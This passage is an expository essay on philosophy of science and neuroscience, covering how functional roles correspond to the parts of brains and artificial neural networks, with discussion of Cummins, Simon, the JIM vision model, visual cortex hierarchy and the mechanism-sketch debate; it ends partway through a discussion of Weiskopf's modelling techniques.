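# How functional roles map onto the parts of layered neural networks

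## Functions, components and the ways they can correspond

Biologists, engineers and psychologists can describe a complicated system by what it does or by what it consists of. A car steers, brakes and turns fuel into motion, and it consists of parts such as axles, pipes and a steel shell. A *functional role*, such as detecting edges in an image, is what something contributes to a capacity of the whole system. A *structural component*, such as a brain area or a single artificial neuron, is a part identified by how the system is built. In a car, functions and components match well enough that a mechanic can change the brakes without touching the steering. Researchers still disagree about how well functions and components match in brains and in the artificial neural networks behind present-day AI systems.

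The disagreement over whether each function has its own part is about two centuries old. In the early 1800s the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall held that every mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, and in 1861 the physician Paul Broca traced a loss of speech to damage in one region. The psychologist Karl Lashley later removed tissue from rats' brains and found that their difficulty with mazes depended on how much he removed and hardly at all on its location. Both sides had evidence, so no single rule about brains could settle the matter, and the same question returned when people began to study the inner workings of artificial networks.

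### Units, layers and attention heads

An artificial neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its smallest working part is the *unit*, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant b, and puts the sum through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training changes the weights and constants in small steps to improve the network's outputs. The engineers decide how many units there are and which ones connect, but they do not decide what any particular unit will respond to. They therefore start with a complete description of the network's structure but know almost nothing about the functions of its parts.

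A *layer* is a set of units or operations that the network applies together at one depth. The brightness values of an image go into the first layer, the first layer's outputs go into the second, and so on. If a layer has 1,000 units, its activity on a given input is a list of 1,000 numbers, or one point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and a direction between the axes is a pattern across many units. *Layer* refers to the network's structure, while a *stage* is a processing step defined by what the system computes there. A network may have more or fewer layers than stages.

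Most language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. A transformer splits its text into words and pieces of words, and for each position in the text it keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Each layer calculates something from the stream and adds the result back in, so a late layer can draw directly on what a much earlier one added. Within a layer, *attention heads* move information between positions. For each position, a head calculates how much weight to give the other positions available to it and brings over a weighted mixture of what they hold. A block of ordinary units then processes each position separately. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its residual stream has 768 numbers for each position.

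### What a functional role is

The philosopher Robert Cummins's account of functions fits this subject best. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that a part's function explains a capacity of the larger system that contains it. For example, a heart's pumping explains how an animal circulates its blood. Most philosophers of his day assumed that stating a thing's function explains why the thing is there. Cummins disagreed. He argued that pumping does not explain why vertebrates have hearts, since an artificial pump can also keep blood moving, and a heart's pumping did not cause that heart to exist.

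His method is to take a capacity and analyse it into simpler capacities which, exercised in the right order, amount to the original one. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do one limited task and because the tasks follow one another in a certain way. Cummins turns this into a definition. A part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do G, if two things hold:

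- x is able to do F in s;
- A adequately explains how s can do G, and does so partly by citing x's ability to do F.

A part has a function only relative to an analysis. A worker on a line that makes two products may have a function in making one of them and none in making the other. Nobody calls making a noise a function of the heart, because the noise plays no part in the familiar analyses of the body. If a psychologist found that the sound of the heartbeat did something for the listener, making that sound would be one of the heart's functions in the psychologist's analysis.

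Cummins's account allows even the general hum of the circulatory system to be "analysed" into the sounds of its parts, which a critic might find too permissive. Cummins accepts the example but replies that some analyses are worth more than others. An analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the capacity under study, when they differ from it in kind, and when the organisation is complicated enough to account for the difference. The analysis of the hum meets none of these conditions, because it explains sounds by sounds. His favourable example is a machine that can store ones and zeros and, through its organisation alone, can solve problems in logic. Analysing a network's ability to recognise faces into multiplication and addition is similarly explanatory.

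Nothing in the definition requires the simpler capacities to belong to separate physical parts. Somebody who knows nothing of cookery can bake a cake by following a recipe, and the analysis of that ability mentions stirring. Stirring is something the whole cook does, and no organ inside the cook is the stirrer. Daniel Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, makes much of this feature, using a case from Cummins's later work. A person with an afterimage on the eye walks towards a wall, and the image seems to shrink. The analysis lists an ability to register the size of the image on the retina, an ability to judge the distance, and an ability to work out apparent size from both. It is a testable account of what the person can do, and it names no region of the brain. (Whether it explains anything without one is a matter of dispute.)

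Usage varies. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, reserves "functional analysis" for explanations in terms of functionally defined components of the brain, distinguishing it from both "structural analysis" and "capacity analysis". A footnote by Cummins about glial cells, which surround and support neurons, illustrates the difference from analysis into physical parts. Glial cells are certainly part of the brain, which is a physically bounded mass of tissue, but it is less certain that they are part of the nervous system, because that depends on whether they figure in an account of how the body responds to stimuli and coordinates its movements.

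### Decomposition and localisation

In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe two tasks in the search for mechanisms. *Functional decomposition* breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities that together produce it. *Localisation* assigns one of those functional roles to a particular structural component. A researcher can do the first without the second, and the two require different evidence.

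Psychologists broke mental tasks into steps long before they could observe a living brain. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people on two tasks, one of which seemed to need an extra mental step, and took the difference as the duration of that step. His method assumes that the list of steps is correct and that the extra step happens after the others, not alongside them. Saul Sternberg's version from the 1960s weakens the second assumption. The experimenter makes a task harder in two ways, first separately and then together. The two changes probably affect different steps if the combined delay equals the sum of the separate delays, and a common step otherwise. Both methods rely only on timing and behaviour, so they don't show where in the brain the steps happen.

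Trying to localise a function can also show that the decomposition needs revising. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described damage outside Broca's region that impaired language in a different way, and he proposed that several areas each do part of the work. Language as a whole was too coarse a function to assign to Broca's region, though Broca's discovery had made that tempting. Decomposition and localisation can fail separately in artificial networks as well. Someone might be right that a network which adds long numbers keeps track of the carried digit, but wrong about which units hold it.

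### Four kinds of mapping

The table gives the main ways a list of roles can match a list of components, and what each would lead an investigator to expect when something breaks.

| Mapping | Everyday example | What happens when a component fails |
|---|---|---|
| One role to one part | The heating element of a kettle heats the water | The kettle still holds and pours water but no longer heats it |
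| One role to many parts | Eight rowers move a boat | The boat slows down, whichever rower stops |
| Many roles to one part | The tongue helps with tasting, chewing and speech | Several abilities suffer together |
| Cross-cutting divisions | The electrical circuits of a house and its rooms | A blown fuse puts out the lights in several rooms, and a fire in one room damages several circuits |

Two divisions of the same thing are *cross-cutting* when the boundaries of one do not follow the boundaries of the other. In a house, the electrician's plan of the circuits and the architect's plan of the rooms are both exact. But the lighting circuit runs through many rooms, and each room has lights on one circuit and sockets on another, so no single room corresponds to the lighting circuit.

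The parts of a program may not match the parts of the computer that runs it. In object-oriented programming, the programmer divides a program into "objects", such as a bank account with its balance and the operations allowed on it. The computer may scatter the data for one account across its memory, and the same processor carries out the operations of every account. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, uses this comparison to argue that the items in a good theory of the mind need not correspond to physical objects in the brain, even if everything in the mind depends on matter. They might correspond to arrangements of matter or to stable patterns of activity.

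Living bodies seem to offer examples too. *Parts as proxies*, a paper on measuring the functional complexity of organisms, questions the practice of counting an animal's types of parts as a substitute for counting its functions, because no one had shown that the two numbers are correlated. Many functions might cross the boundaries between parts. The paper suggests the example of the fight-or-flight response, which readies much of the body for an emergency at once.

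The kind of mapping also depends on how finely one divides the system. Cummins discusses the kidneys, which clean the blood. They are two parts with one role if counted singly, and one part with one role if counted as a pair. On his account, each kidney has a function even though the other can usually clean the blood alone. The same will apply to an attention head with a near-duplicate in the next layer, so anyone who says that a role does or does not sit in one component has to say what counts as a component.

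### When a system comes apart into pieces

In *The architecture of complexity*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1962) used interactions to explain what makes a division into parts a good one. He imagined a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. Some hours later, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. Several days later, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

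Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. It is large when the two share a partition inside a room, small when a room wall lies between them, and zero when they do not touch. In a grid of these rates with the cubicles grouped by room, the large values all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is below some small ε. Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each block behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, but over a long time it depends on them only in aggregate, so an observer can learn nearly all that matters from one thermometer per room.

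How decomposable a system is therefore depends on how small an ε one requires. Simon granted that very few possible systems have this property, but thought it common in nature. For example, a typical covalent bond within a molecule has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and a hydrogen bond about 10. He noted that an economy is an awkward case because most industries deal with only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of the paper, found Simon too optimistic. He argued that the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, and that a weak one may have effects that nobody can predict in general.

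The residual stream raises a difficulty like that of household consumption. Every layer adds to it and every later layer can read from it, so the wiring of a transformer does little to limit interaction between layers at different depths. Any blocks of strong interaction are in the values of the trained weights, and one has to measure them.

Weiskopf points out in *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* that Simon's hierarchy can be read spatially, with small things inside larger ones, or by strength of interaction. The difference matters for every question about location. On the second reading, a bank is one subsystem because its offices deal with each other so much, even if they are in forty towns. The difference doesn't show in the heat example because the cubicles that interact most are also neighbours.

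Wimsatt (1974), in *Complexity and Organization*, started from Simon's paper and added a test that uses several descriptions of a system. The test is to divide the system into parts according to each description and check whether the boundaries fall in the same places. In a lump of granite they roughly do, because grains that differ in chemical composition also differ in hardness and density. In a fruit fly they do not, because the organs, the cell types and the chemical gradients that guided its growth divide the body along different lines. Wimsatt calls a system like the fruit fly *descriptively complex*. He calls it *interactionally complex* if strong causal interactions also cross the boundaries, so that someone who uses only one description will miss important causes.

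The ecologist Richard Levins distinguished between systems that people put together from ready-made parts and systems whose parts evolved together. In evolved systems, it can be hard even to say what the relevant parts are. Wimsatt later argued that one may need several complementary decompositions to describe them. Trained networks are like evolved systems in at least one respect. Training usually changes all the weights together, and it doesn't reserve any group of weights for one job unless the engineers add a special rule.

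### "Distributed" and "not decomposable"

A role is *distributed* when many components carry it out together. A capacity is *not decomposable* when no analysis divides it into simpler capacities that are even roughly independent. The lighting circuit of a house is distributed over its rooms, but it is still a distinct system with its own fuse, so an electrician can switch it off and leave the cooker running. Cummins's comparison of a synthesizer with a bell can illustrate a capacity that resists analysis. The two may make similar sounds, but the synthesizer does so through organised steps that could be drawn as a flow chart. The bell's note comes from the vibration of the whole piece of metal, so a flow chart would add nothing to an explanation of it.

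Failing to find where a function is carried out does not show that the function has no separable parts. Lashley's result fits at least two explanations. Remembering the maze may have been a single role distributed thinly over the cortex. Or the rats may have used sight, touch and smell, separate roles each localised in a fairly definite region, so that any large injury would have deprived them of something useful.

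A description of a role as "distributed" must also say what the role is distributed over. In an artificial network, a role may depend on a fixed pattern across 500 units, with no single unit having that role. But the pattern is one direction in the layer's space of activity, so a researcher who knows the direction can measure its strength with a weighted sum, or remove it and leave the other directions unchanged. The worst case for any analysis would be what Wimsatt calls a *causal thicket*, a network of causes so richly connected that no orderly division into levels or viewpoints captures it. He suspected that much of psychology and the social sciences consists of thickets, or of a mixture of thickets and tidier structures.

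### Ablation, patching and double dissociation

Most attempts to localise a role interfere with the system. *Ablation* means removing a part, or setting its activity to zero, and then testing what the system can no longer do. Lashley used a knife, but ablating part of an artificial network takes only a line of code and is reversible. Some researchers set the part's activity to its average instead of zero, to disturb the rest of the network less. Inferring a part's normal role from what is lost after ablation is harder.

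*Activation patching* replaces a part's activity with the activity it had on another input. For example, one might run a language model on "The capital of Italy is", store the output of one attention head, and substitute it for the same head's output while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the head's output carries something that influences which city the model names.

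In a *double dissociation*, damage to one part impairs function A but spares function B, while damage to another part impairs B but spares A. The first result alone might only mean that A is more demanding and so is the first to suffer from any damage. The second result makes that explanation much less likely.

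## Processing stages and anatomical areas in visual cortex

Psychologists have written models that divide visual object recognition into steps, and anatomists have mapped the areas of cortex that visual signals pass through. Both produce diagrams of boxes stacked from simple to complex. Weiskopf considered whether the boxes in a model called JIM would line up with those in a well-known map of the monkey's visual areas, and concluded that they probably would not.

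### The seven layers of JIM

JIM is short for "John and Irv's Model", after John Hummel and Irving Biederman, who published it in 1992. It builds on Biederman's earlier hypothesis that people recognise objects by their arrangement of *geons*, simple solid shapes such as blocks, cylinders and cones. A mug is an upright cylinder with a curved tube at its side, and the same two shapes make a bucket if the tube arches over the top. Because geons are three-dimensional, one description of a mug fits many viewing angles.

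The model has seven layers:

- L1 is a simplified retina, which holds the object as a line drawing composed of edges.
- L2 contains three separate networks. One finds vertices, the points where edges meet. Another finds axes of symmetry, and the third finds "blobs", which are roughly outlined filled regions.
- L3 uses the output of L2 to work out the attributes of each geon: whether its axis is straight or curved, whether its cross-section is straight-sided or round, its size, its orientation, and how elongated it is. A full set of values picks out one geon.
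- L4 and L5 compare the sizes, orientations and positions in L3 and represent relations between geons, such as *above*, *below* and *beside*.
- L6 has cells that each stand for one geon together with its relations to the others. A curved tube beside a cylinder activates a different cell from a curved tube above one.
- L7 adds up the activity of L6 over time and settles on an identity for the object.

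If a scene contains two geons and the units for "curved", "straight", "above" and "below" are all active, later layers cannot determine which shape is on top. JIM solves this by having units that describe the same geon fire in synchrony. To keep distant units synchronized, Hummel and Biederman added links, separate from the ordinary connections, that carry signals infinitely fast. They admitted that this was unrealistic but argued that the task required much less speed.

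JIM does about as well as people on several tests. Both recognise an object almost equally well when its picture changes size, moves sideways or is mirrored, and both do worse when the picture rotates in its own plane. This agreement supports the model as a whole more strongly than it supports each step. The earlier version described in *Dynamic Binding* already has cells for vertices and axes of symmetry, on the grounds that these properties survive a change of viewpoint. But in the 1992 tests, Hummel and Biederman entered the axes of symmetry by hand because they had not solved the hard problem of computing them. The tests also don't show where in the brain any of the steps takes place.

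### Ten levels of visual areas

In *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, Felleman and Van Essen (1991) compiled a database of published reports of connections between cortical areas in the macaque monkey. They counted 25 areas that deal mainly or only with vision and 7 that combine vision with other functions. Researchers had reported 305 of the 992 possible one-way connections among these 32 areas (32 × 31), a little under a third.

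Anatomists ordered the visual areas by looking at the layers where the connections between them start and end. The cortex is a folded sheet about 2 mm thick, with six layers numbered from the surface down. An anatomist can inject a tracer into one area and see which layers of another area its fibres end in. If they end mainly in layer 4, the connection is classed as *ascending*. If they avoid layer 4, often ending densely in layer 1, it is *descending*. If they end about equally in all layers, it is *lateral*. Other tracers travel backwards along the fibres and show which cells they come from. An origin above layer 4 suggests an ascending connection and an origin below it suggests a descending one, but a mixture of the two doesn't distinguish between the types.

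The remaining task is to give each area a level ℓ, a whole number, that respects these relations. For a connection from area A to area B:

- if it is ascending, ℓ(B) > ℓ(A);
- if it is descending, ℓ(B) < ℓ(A);
- if it is lateral, ℓ(B) = ℓ(A).

These conditions fix only the order, so a connection may skip levels. The macaque's visual areas fitted into ten levels, with the primary visual cortex (V1) at the bottom. Many areas share the middle levels, with six at level 5, seven at level 7 and five at level 8. Some connections did not fit the order. These were more common towards the top, where many areas' levels were also less certain.

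The resulting hierarchy depends partly on the rules for interpreting connections. Other anatomists had doubted that the cat's visual cortex forms a hierarchy, mainly because some connections expected to be ascending started both above and below layer 4. Felleman and Van Essen treated such mixed origins as uninformative, and then fitted 16 areas with 62 connections into eight levels, with a few exceptions. They also warned that it would take recordings and behavioural tests to determine whether each level is a distinct stage of processing.

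"Layer" can therefore refer to a part of a model or a part of the cortex, and neither is the same as a level.

| Term | What it refers to | How many | How researchers identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model layer | A group of units in JIM that carries out a step | 7 | The modellers specify it |
| Level | The rank of an area in the hierarchy | 10 in the macaque's visual cortex | They work it out from the connections between areas |
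| Cortical layer | A sheet of cells within the thickness of the cortex | 6 | They see it in stained tissue |

V1 has all six cortical layers but occupies a single level. A model layer in JIM is designed as a processing stage, whereas levels and cortical layers describe the brain's structure.

### Two reasons to expect a mismatch

Weiskopf gives two reasons why JIM's layers are unlikely to match these areas. First, the model goes directly from edges to vertices, but the brain probably has several steps in between, so some areas would have no matching layer. Second, L2 has separate networks for vertices, axes and blobs, but visual cortex may not have a separate map for each. The same cells might carry all three kinds of information, or cells in several areas might together process one kind.

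The missing steps matter less, because a modeller could add them or pair one model layer with a group of neighbouring areas. If the maps are missing, such regrouping will not help, because the model's divisions then cut across the brain's. Weiskopf does not see this as a problem for JIM, since he thinks the layers need only correspond to some stable pattern of organisation that performs the right function.

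His second reason is only a possibility, and he cites no recordings showing that the three maps are absent. The wiring is a stronger reason for doubt. Activity in JIM runs one way, from L1 to L7, while most visual areas that send fibres to another area also receive fibres from it. An area that receives input from both higher and lower areas could contribute to an early step and then to a later one.

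### What the cells in an area respond to

There is good evidence that areas differ in function. A neuron's *receptive field* is the part of the visual scene where a stimulus can make it respond. Receptive fields are tiny in V1 and grow from level to level, until some in the temporal and parietal lobes cover nearly the whole scene. New kinds of response also appear beyond V1. Felleman and Van Essen cite recordings in which many cells in V2, but none in V1, responded to patterns that make people see a contour where there is no line. In the middle temporal area, MT, some cells respond to the overall direction of a complex moving pattern, while V1 cells respond to the motion of its separate stripes. Some cells in the lower temporal lobe respond selectively to faces.

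These findings fit a sequence of stages from simple to complex, but not every property has its own area. Cells selective for line orientation are common in more than one processing stream, as are cells selective for the small differences between the two eyes' images that indicate depth. Felleman and Van Essen suggest why this might be good design. In the retina, M cells respond well to rapid change and P cells to fine detail. MT gets most of its input through M cells, but a slowly moving object, or one with only fine detail, may mainly excite P cells. A system that must detect motion over a wide range of speeds therefore does better with some input from both.

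A cell's selective response also does not show what the cell contributes, and removing the area is a better test. For example, cells in V2 respond to illusory contours, but *The Time Course of Segmentation and Cue-Selectivity in the Human Visual Cortex* reports that removing V4 severely impairs the perception of these contours, while removing V2 does not. V2 may be one of several sources of the information, or it may receive a result computed elsewhere.

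### V1 at different moments

The most direct evidence against pairing each area with one stage comes from V1, the area that seems most obviously suited to edge detection. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes experiments in which Victor Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema recorded from V1 in awake monkeys. The monkeys saw a square patch of slanted line segments on a background of segments slanted the other way. About 40 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the neurons responded according to the slant of the lines. About 40 milliseconds later, the same neurons responded to the borders of the square, and after roughly another 40 milliseconds, they distinguished the whole square from its background.

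The first response depends on what lies inside a neuron's own receptive field. Later responses also depend on what surrounds it, since a short line in the middle of the square looks the same as any other short line with the same slant. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity* describes the same general sequence, in which signals from the retina first sweep through the lower and higher areas, and the edges of the figure then produce extra activity.

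Lesions help explain where the late signals come from. When the experimenters removed visual areas beyond V1, the neurons still responded to the slant of the lines and to the borders, but they no longer marked out the square as a whole. *Proto-Object Based Saliency Model With Texture Detection Channel* attributes the loss to damage in V3 or higher areas, and suggests that the border signal comes from V2 or interactions within V1.

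V1 activity alone doesn't show which stage of processing is under way, because that also depends on when the activity occurs. In JIM's terms, the early response resembles L1, and the later ones involve regions and their boundaries, which first appear in L2 and L3. Timing would matter even if V1 had only one role, with higher areas working out where the square is and V1 only receiving the result. The lesions are compatible with that reading, because they show that the late signal depends on higher areas but not what V1 then does with it.

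V1 is also a large component, and dividing it more finely might separate its roles. *Feedback contribution to surface motion perception in the human early visual cortex* describes recordings from different cortical layers of monkey V1. Activity from incoming signals was linked to the texture, activity from horizontal connections to the borders, and activity from feedback to the figure. The feedback was strongest in the upper and lower cortical layers, where descending fibres end. The paper's own human brain scans only partly match these results, because the feedback signal was strong near the surface but not in the deep layers.

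Researchers recently looked for the same separation in people by scanning ten volunteers in Leipzig, at a resolution of 0.9 mm, as they viewed 24 pictures of everyday objects. Scans are too slow to show the order of events, so the researchers combined them with scalp recordings from 32 people who had seen the same pictures in an earlier experiment. For each pair of pictures, they measured how much the patterns of activity differed in each cortical layer of the scans and at each moment of the scalp recordings. If the scalp recordings at some moment separated the same pairs as a cortical layer did, they took this as a sign that the layer was processing the pictures then.

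In early visual cortex (V1 to V3), the match with the middle layer peaked at 100 milliseconds and the match with the upper and lower layers at 140. In a higher region that responds to whole objects, the match with the middle layer peaked at 160 milliseconds and the match with the upper layer at 400. A comparison with an artificial network suggested that the late signal in the higher region carried more complex features than the early one, and the researchers attributed the late signal to feedback. They found no such change in early visual cortex, and so no evidence of feedback from higher areas there. They did not conclude that V1 lacks feedback, because veins blur the signal towards the surface and a 0.9 mm sample can mix neighbouring layers. The late activity in human V1 is therefore much harder to interpret than the monkey recordings.

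### MT in different contexts

Burnston (2015), in *Perceptual Context and the Nature of Neural Function*, uses MT to argue more broadly against *absolutism*, his term for the assumption that a single description of each area's function explains its activity in every context. He finds this assumption on both sides of the old dispute about localisation, among phrenologists such as Gall and among the critics who rejected localisation because they could find no such single descriptions.

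Burnston argues that MT, usually described as a motion detector, also represents depth, and that its role depends on the visual information available. One source of depth information is *disparity*, the difference between a point's positions in the two eyes' images. Absolute disparity depends on where the eyes are pointing. Relative disparity is the difference between two points' disparities, so it stays the same when the eyes move. In recordings by Krug and Parker that Burnston discusses, one cell responded consistently to relative disparity but variably to absolute disparity, and another did the opposite.

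Burnston argues that absolutism cannot be defended by finding a more abstract function that covers both motion and depth. The description of that function must also distinguish MT from other areas, which becomes harder as the description gets broader. On his *contextualist* view, an area can do different things under different conditions, and researchers can still localise its functions if they state the conditions.

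A theory that assigns MT different functions in different contexts is testable only if those contexts are specific and repeatable, so that someone who knows what information a scene contains can predict what MT will contribute. Otherwise, no recording could count against the claim that MT detects motion except when it does something else. This version of localisation gives up a single permanent label for each area, but still holds that MT itself performs the function in each context.

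### Columns without borders

If whole areas are too large to have one role each, smaller parts might each have one. The best-known candidate is the *cortical column*, which runs through all the cortical layers at right angles to them. Vernon Mountcastle proposed it in the 1950s after recording from the part of the cat's cortex that deals with bodily sensation and finding that cells above and below one another responded to the same kind of stimulus. Researchers found a similar arrangement in visual cortex, and many came to regard the column as the basic unit of the whole cortex.

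Fifty years after the discovery of the cortical column, Horton and Adams (2005) reviewed the evidence in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* and reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, traces their claim to ambiguities in the concept, conflicting evidence and comparisons between species.

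It is unclear whether the column is an anatomical structure. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, responses change abruptly about every half millimetre along the cortex, but stained tissue shows no borders there. Mountcastle later proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, whose cells were supposed to connect more strongly with each other than with their neighbours. In one analysis using better methods, about 90 per cent of the synapses connected with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre outside the minicolumn, which counts against this proposal too. By Simon's test of near-decomposability, a group with that many outside connections is a poor candidate for a separate part.

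Some neuroscientists still think columns are the cortex's working units. *Columnar connectome* argues that the tens of thousands of neurons in a column differ from one another but share a preference for some stimulus, and that several recording and imaging methods show them responding together. This is good evidence that neighbouring cells have similar responses, but it doesn't show that the cortex needs the grouping to work. Horton and Adams doubted that the grouping had any function.

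### Face-selective regions and the borders of areas

The strongest case for localisation is in the temporal lobe. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described a region on its underside, the *fusiform face area*, that responds more to faces than to other objects. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues reported a region of monkey cortex that consisted entirely of face-selective cells. Later work found a set of connected face patches, each only a few millimetres across. They seem to form a series. The early patches respond to features and depend on the angle of view, later ones respond to the whole face from any angle, and the last process identity and familiarity. This arrangement is close to a match between processing stages and anatomical areas.

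In an April 2026 preprint, *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*, Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues tested whether these patches are linked in people. They used data from eight volunteers, each scanned for many hours. After finding the patches that responded to faces, they took the one that was probably the fusiform face area and measured how strongly its activity at rest correlated with activity elsewhere. In seven of the eight people, it correlated more strongly with the other face patches than with the same set of patches rotated at random to other places on the cortex. Patches for objects and for places gave similar results.

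The patches do not match the areas that anatomists recognise by cell type and layering. The mismatch grew with better data, although many researchers, including Gordon and colleagues, had blamed such mismatches on poor imaging and expected them to disappear as data improved. In 27 people scanned repeatedly, Gordon and colleagues found an average of 137 *chains*, each with three or four separate patches that were active together. They laid the chains over an atlas of 140 tissue-defined areas, which covers 77 per cent of the cortex. Each area contained 2.5 patches on average, and in 79 per cent of chains every patch fell in a different area.

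Still, an average of 64.5 per cent of a patch lay inside a single area, more than when the experimenters rotated the areas at random. Some of the remainder may be due to misalignment, because the atlas comes from other people's brains and no one can yet trace these borders in a living person. The patches were far denser in the frontal lobes than in primary sensory cortex, where functional and anatomical maps agree reasonably well. The poor fit between patches and areas is therefore a weaker objection to localisation in V1 than in regions that combine vision with memory and planning.

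Gordon and colleagues propose that each tissue-defined area performs one type of operation and that each chain applies a series of these operations to one kind of content, such as faces. They compare this to two factory assembly lines that share machinery, one making plastic toys and the other plastic cutlery. If they are right, the areas and chains cross in an orderly way, and one needs to know both to say what a patch does. Experience also helps form the chains, since patches for a category do not develop in animals that never see examples of it. The evidence for the chains is fairly strong for a preprint, as the same pattern appeared in every person studied. The claim that neighbouring patches in one area perform the same operation on different contents is still a conjecture, because scans of this kind show which places are active together but not what they compute.

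## Whether a functional role must have a location to explain anything

JIM, a model of object recognition, performs much as people do, but its stages probably have no cortical areas of their own. Some philosophers of science hold that such a model is at best a partial explanation until someone finds the parts of the brain that carry out its steps. Others, including Weiskopf, think it could explain object recognition even if no such parts exist.

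### The mechanism-sketch argument

In 2011 the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that explanations in psychology are unfinished versions of explanations in neuroscience. Neuroscientists usually give *mechanistic* explanations. They divide a system into physical parts, describe what each part does, and show how their organised activity produces the capacity they want to explain. To explain how a neuron fires, for instance, they describe the channels in its membrane and the movement of ions through them. A *mechanism sketch* is a mechanistic explanation with gaps, often covered by a labelled box or a vague verb such as "regulates".

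A functional analysis of the kind Cummins described need not mention physical parts at all. Piccinini and Craver hold that it is therefore a sketch, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone adds the missing structures. Following *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, one can set out their argument in four steps:

1. Psychologists explain mental capacities by functional analysis.
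2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. Therefore, psychologists' explanations are incomplete mechanistic explanations.

Most people in the debate accept the first step, and the third is true by definition, so the dispute is about the second. Piccinini and Craver support it by pointing out that two models can propose different internal processes and still predict the same behaviour. Behavioural evidence alone can't show which process people actually use, and a model that merely predicts behaviour correctly does not explain it. Piccinini and Craver think that choosing between the models requires facts about the system's components.

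They apply this reasoning to three kinds of functional analysis. A *task analysis* divides a capacity into simpler capacities of the whole person, as a recipe divides cooking a dish into steps. A *boxology* divides the system into components defined by what they do, such as a store of familiar faces. The third kind refers to internal states such as beliefs and desires.

In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf identifies two claims in the argument and rejects both. The first is that psychological and neuroscientific explanations are of the same type. The second is that psychological explanations are sketches for neuroscientists to complete. The second does not follow from the first, because a psychological model could be both mechanistic and complete.

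### Craver's demand for real components

Craver had already stated the demand behind the argument in a 2007 book. He granted that a diagram of boxes and arrows can describe a program that turns the right inputs into the right outputs. But if the boxes and arrows do not correspond to real components and activities, he argued, the diagram either redescribes what the system does or shows one way the system might do it. His example of a redescription is the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which relate the voltage across a neuron's membrane to how easily ions pass through it. The equations make good predictions but do not explain how the membrane's ion channels open and close.

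According to Weiskopf, who calls this demand the Real Components Constraint, Craver gives four criteria for a real part of a mechanism:

- it has a stable cluster of properties;
- it is robust, meaning that several independent methods can detect it;
- people can intervene on it and manipulate it;
- it is physiologically plausible, in the sense that it exists under regular, non-pathological conditions.

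Location is not on the list, although Craver says elsewhere that finding where things happen and how the parts are arranged is crucial to confirming a mechanism.

Craver also distinguishes two ways to assess a model. Weiskopf takes these to be how well the evidence supports the model and how accurately it represents the system, and he argues that both apply even to an analysis that names no parts. For example, a psychologist might break down a child's ability to do division into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. These are all abilities of the whole child, but the analysis could still be wrong, and the psychologist can check it by testing for each ability separately. Such analyses can also differ in detail. A psychologist might say only that people can rotate a mental image, or might add that they rotate it two degrees at a time.

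### Models with parts that the brain may lack

Most models in cognitive psychology look more mechanistic than the analysis of division. They have components, and the arrows between them stand for causes. Besides JIM, Weiskopf discusses ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, two models of how people sort things into categories.

ALCOVE, which Kruschke published in 1992, compares a new item with remembered examples. Each property that might matter, such as colour or shape, has an input node. An *attentional gate* on each input sets how much that property counts in the current task. Each remembered example has a node that becomes more active the more it resembles the new item, and these nodes in turn activate nodes for categories. The most active category node gives the answer. In a simple version, the distance between a new item x and a remembered example y is

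d = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

where the weights w are the settings of the gates, and similarity falls with distance as e^(−d). Suppose that a new bird differs from a remembered one by 1 unit in colour and 2 units in shape. If both weights are 0.5, the distance is 1.5 and the similarity about 0.22. If attention shifts so that colour has a weight of 0.9 and shape 0.1, the distance falls to 1.1 and the similarity rises to about 0.33.

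SUSTAIN, published by Love and colleagues in 2004, mostly stores averages of similar examples instead of the examples themselves. It can also fill in a property missing from the input, such as whether an animal that looks like a cat meows. Researchers have compared both models with many sets of experimental results.

Weiskopf claims that models like these have parts and depict causes without being models of mechanisms. The components of a good mechanistic model correspond to parts of the system, but psychologists use three techniques that can break this correspondence.

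The first is *reification*, which treats something as a single stable object when the system contains no such object. Just and Carpenter's 1992 model of how people understand sentences includes a limited supply of "activation", which storage and processing both draw on. Just and colleagues say that this supply corresponds to a set of resources, including the function of chemical transmitters, the metabolism that supports the cells, and the connections and condition of the tissue, so no single thing in the brain is the supply. Combining these resources lets a modeller represent a brain injury, or the difference between two readers, as a change in one quantity.

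*Functional abstraction* divides a system according to what happens in it, even if the divisions cut across its physical groupings. Weiskopf's main example is the division of JIM, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN into layer-like stages. Another example is the gates in ALCOVE, where attention affects categorisation in the model. The gates mean only that attention has this effect, which needn't happen at any one place in the brain.

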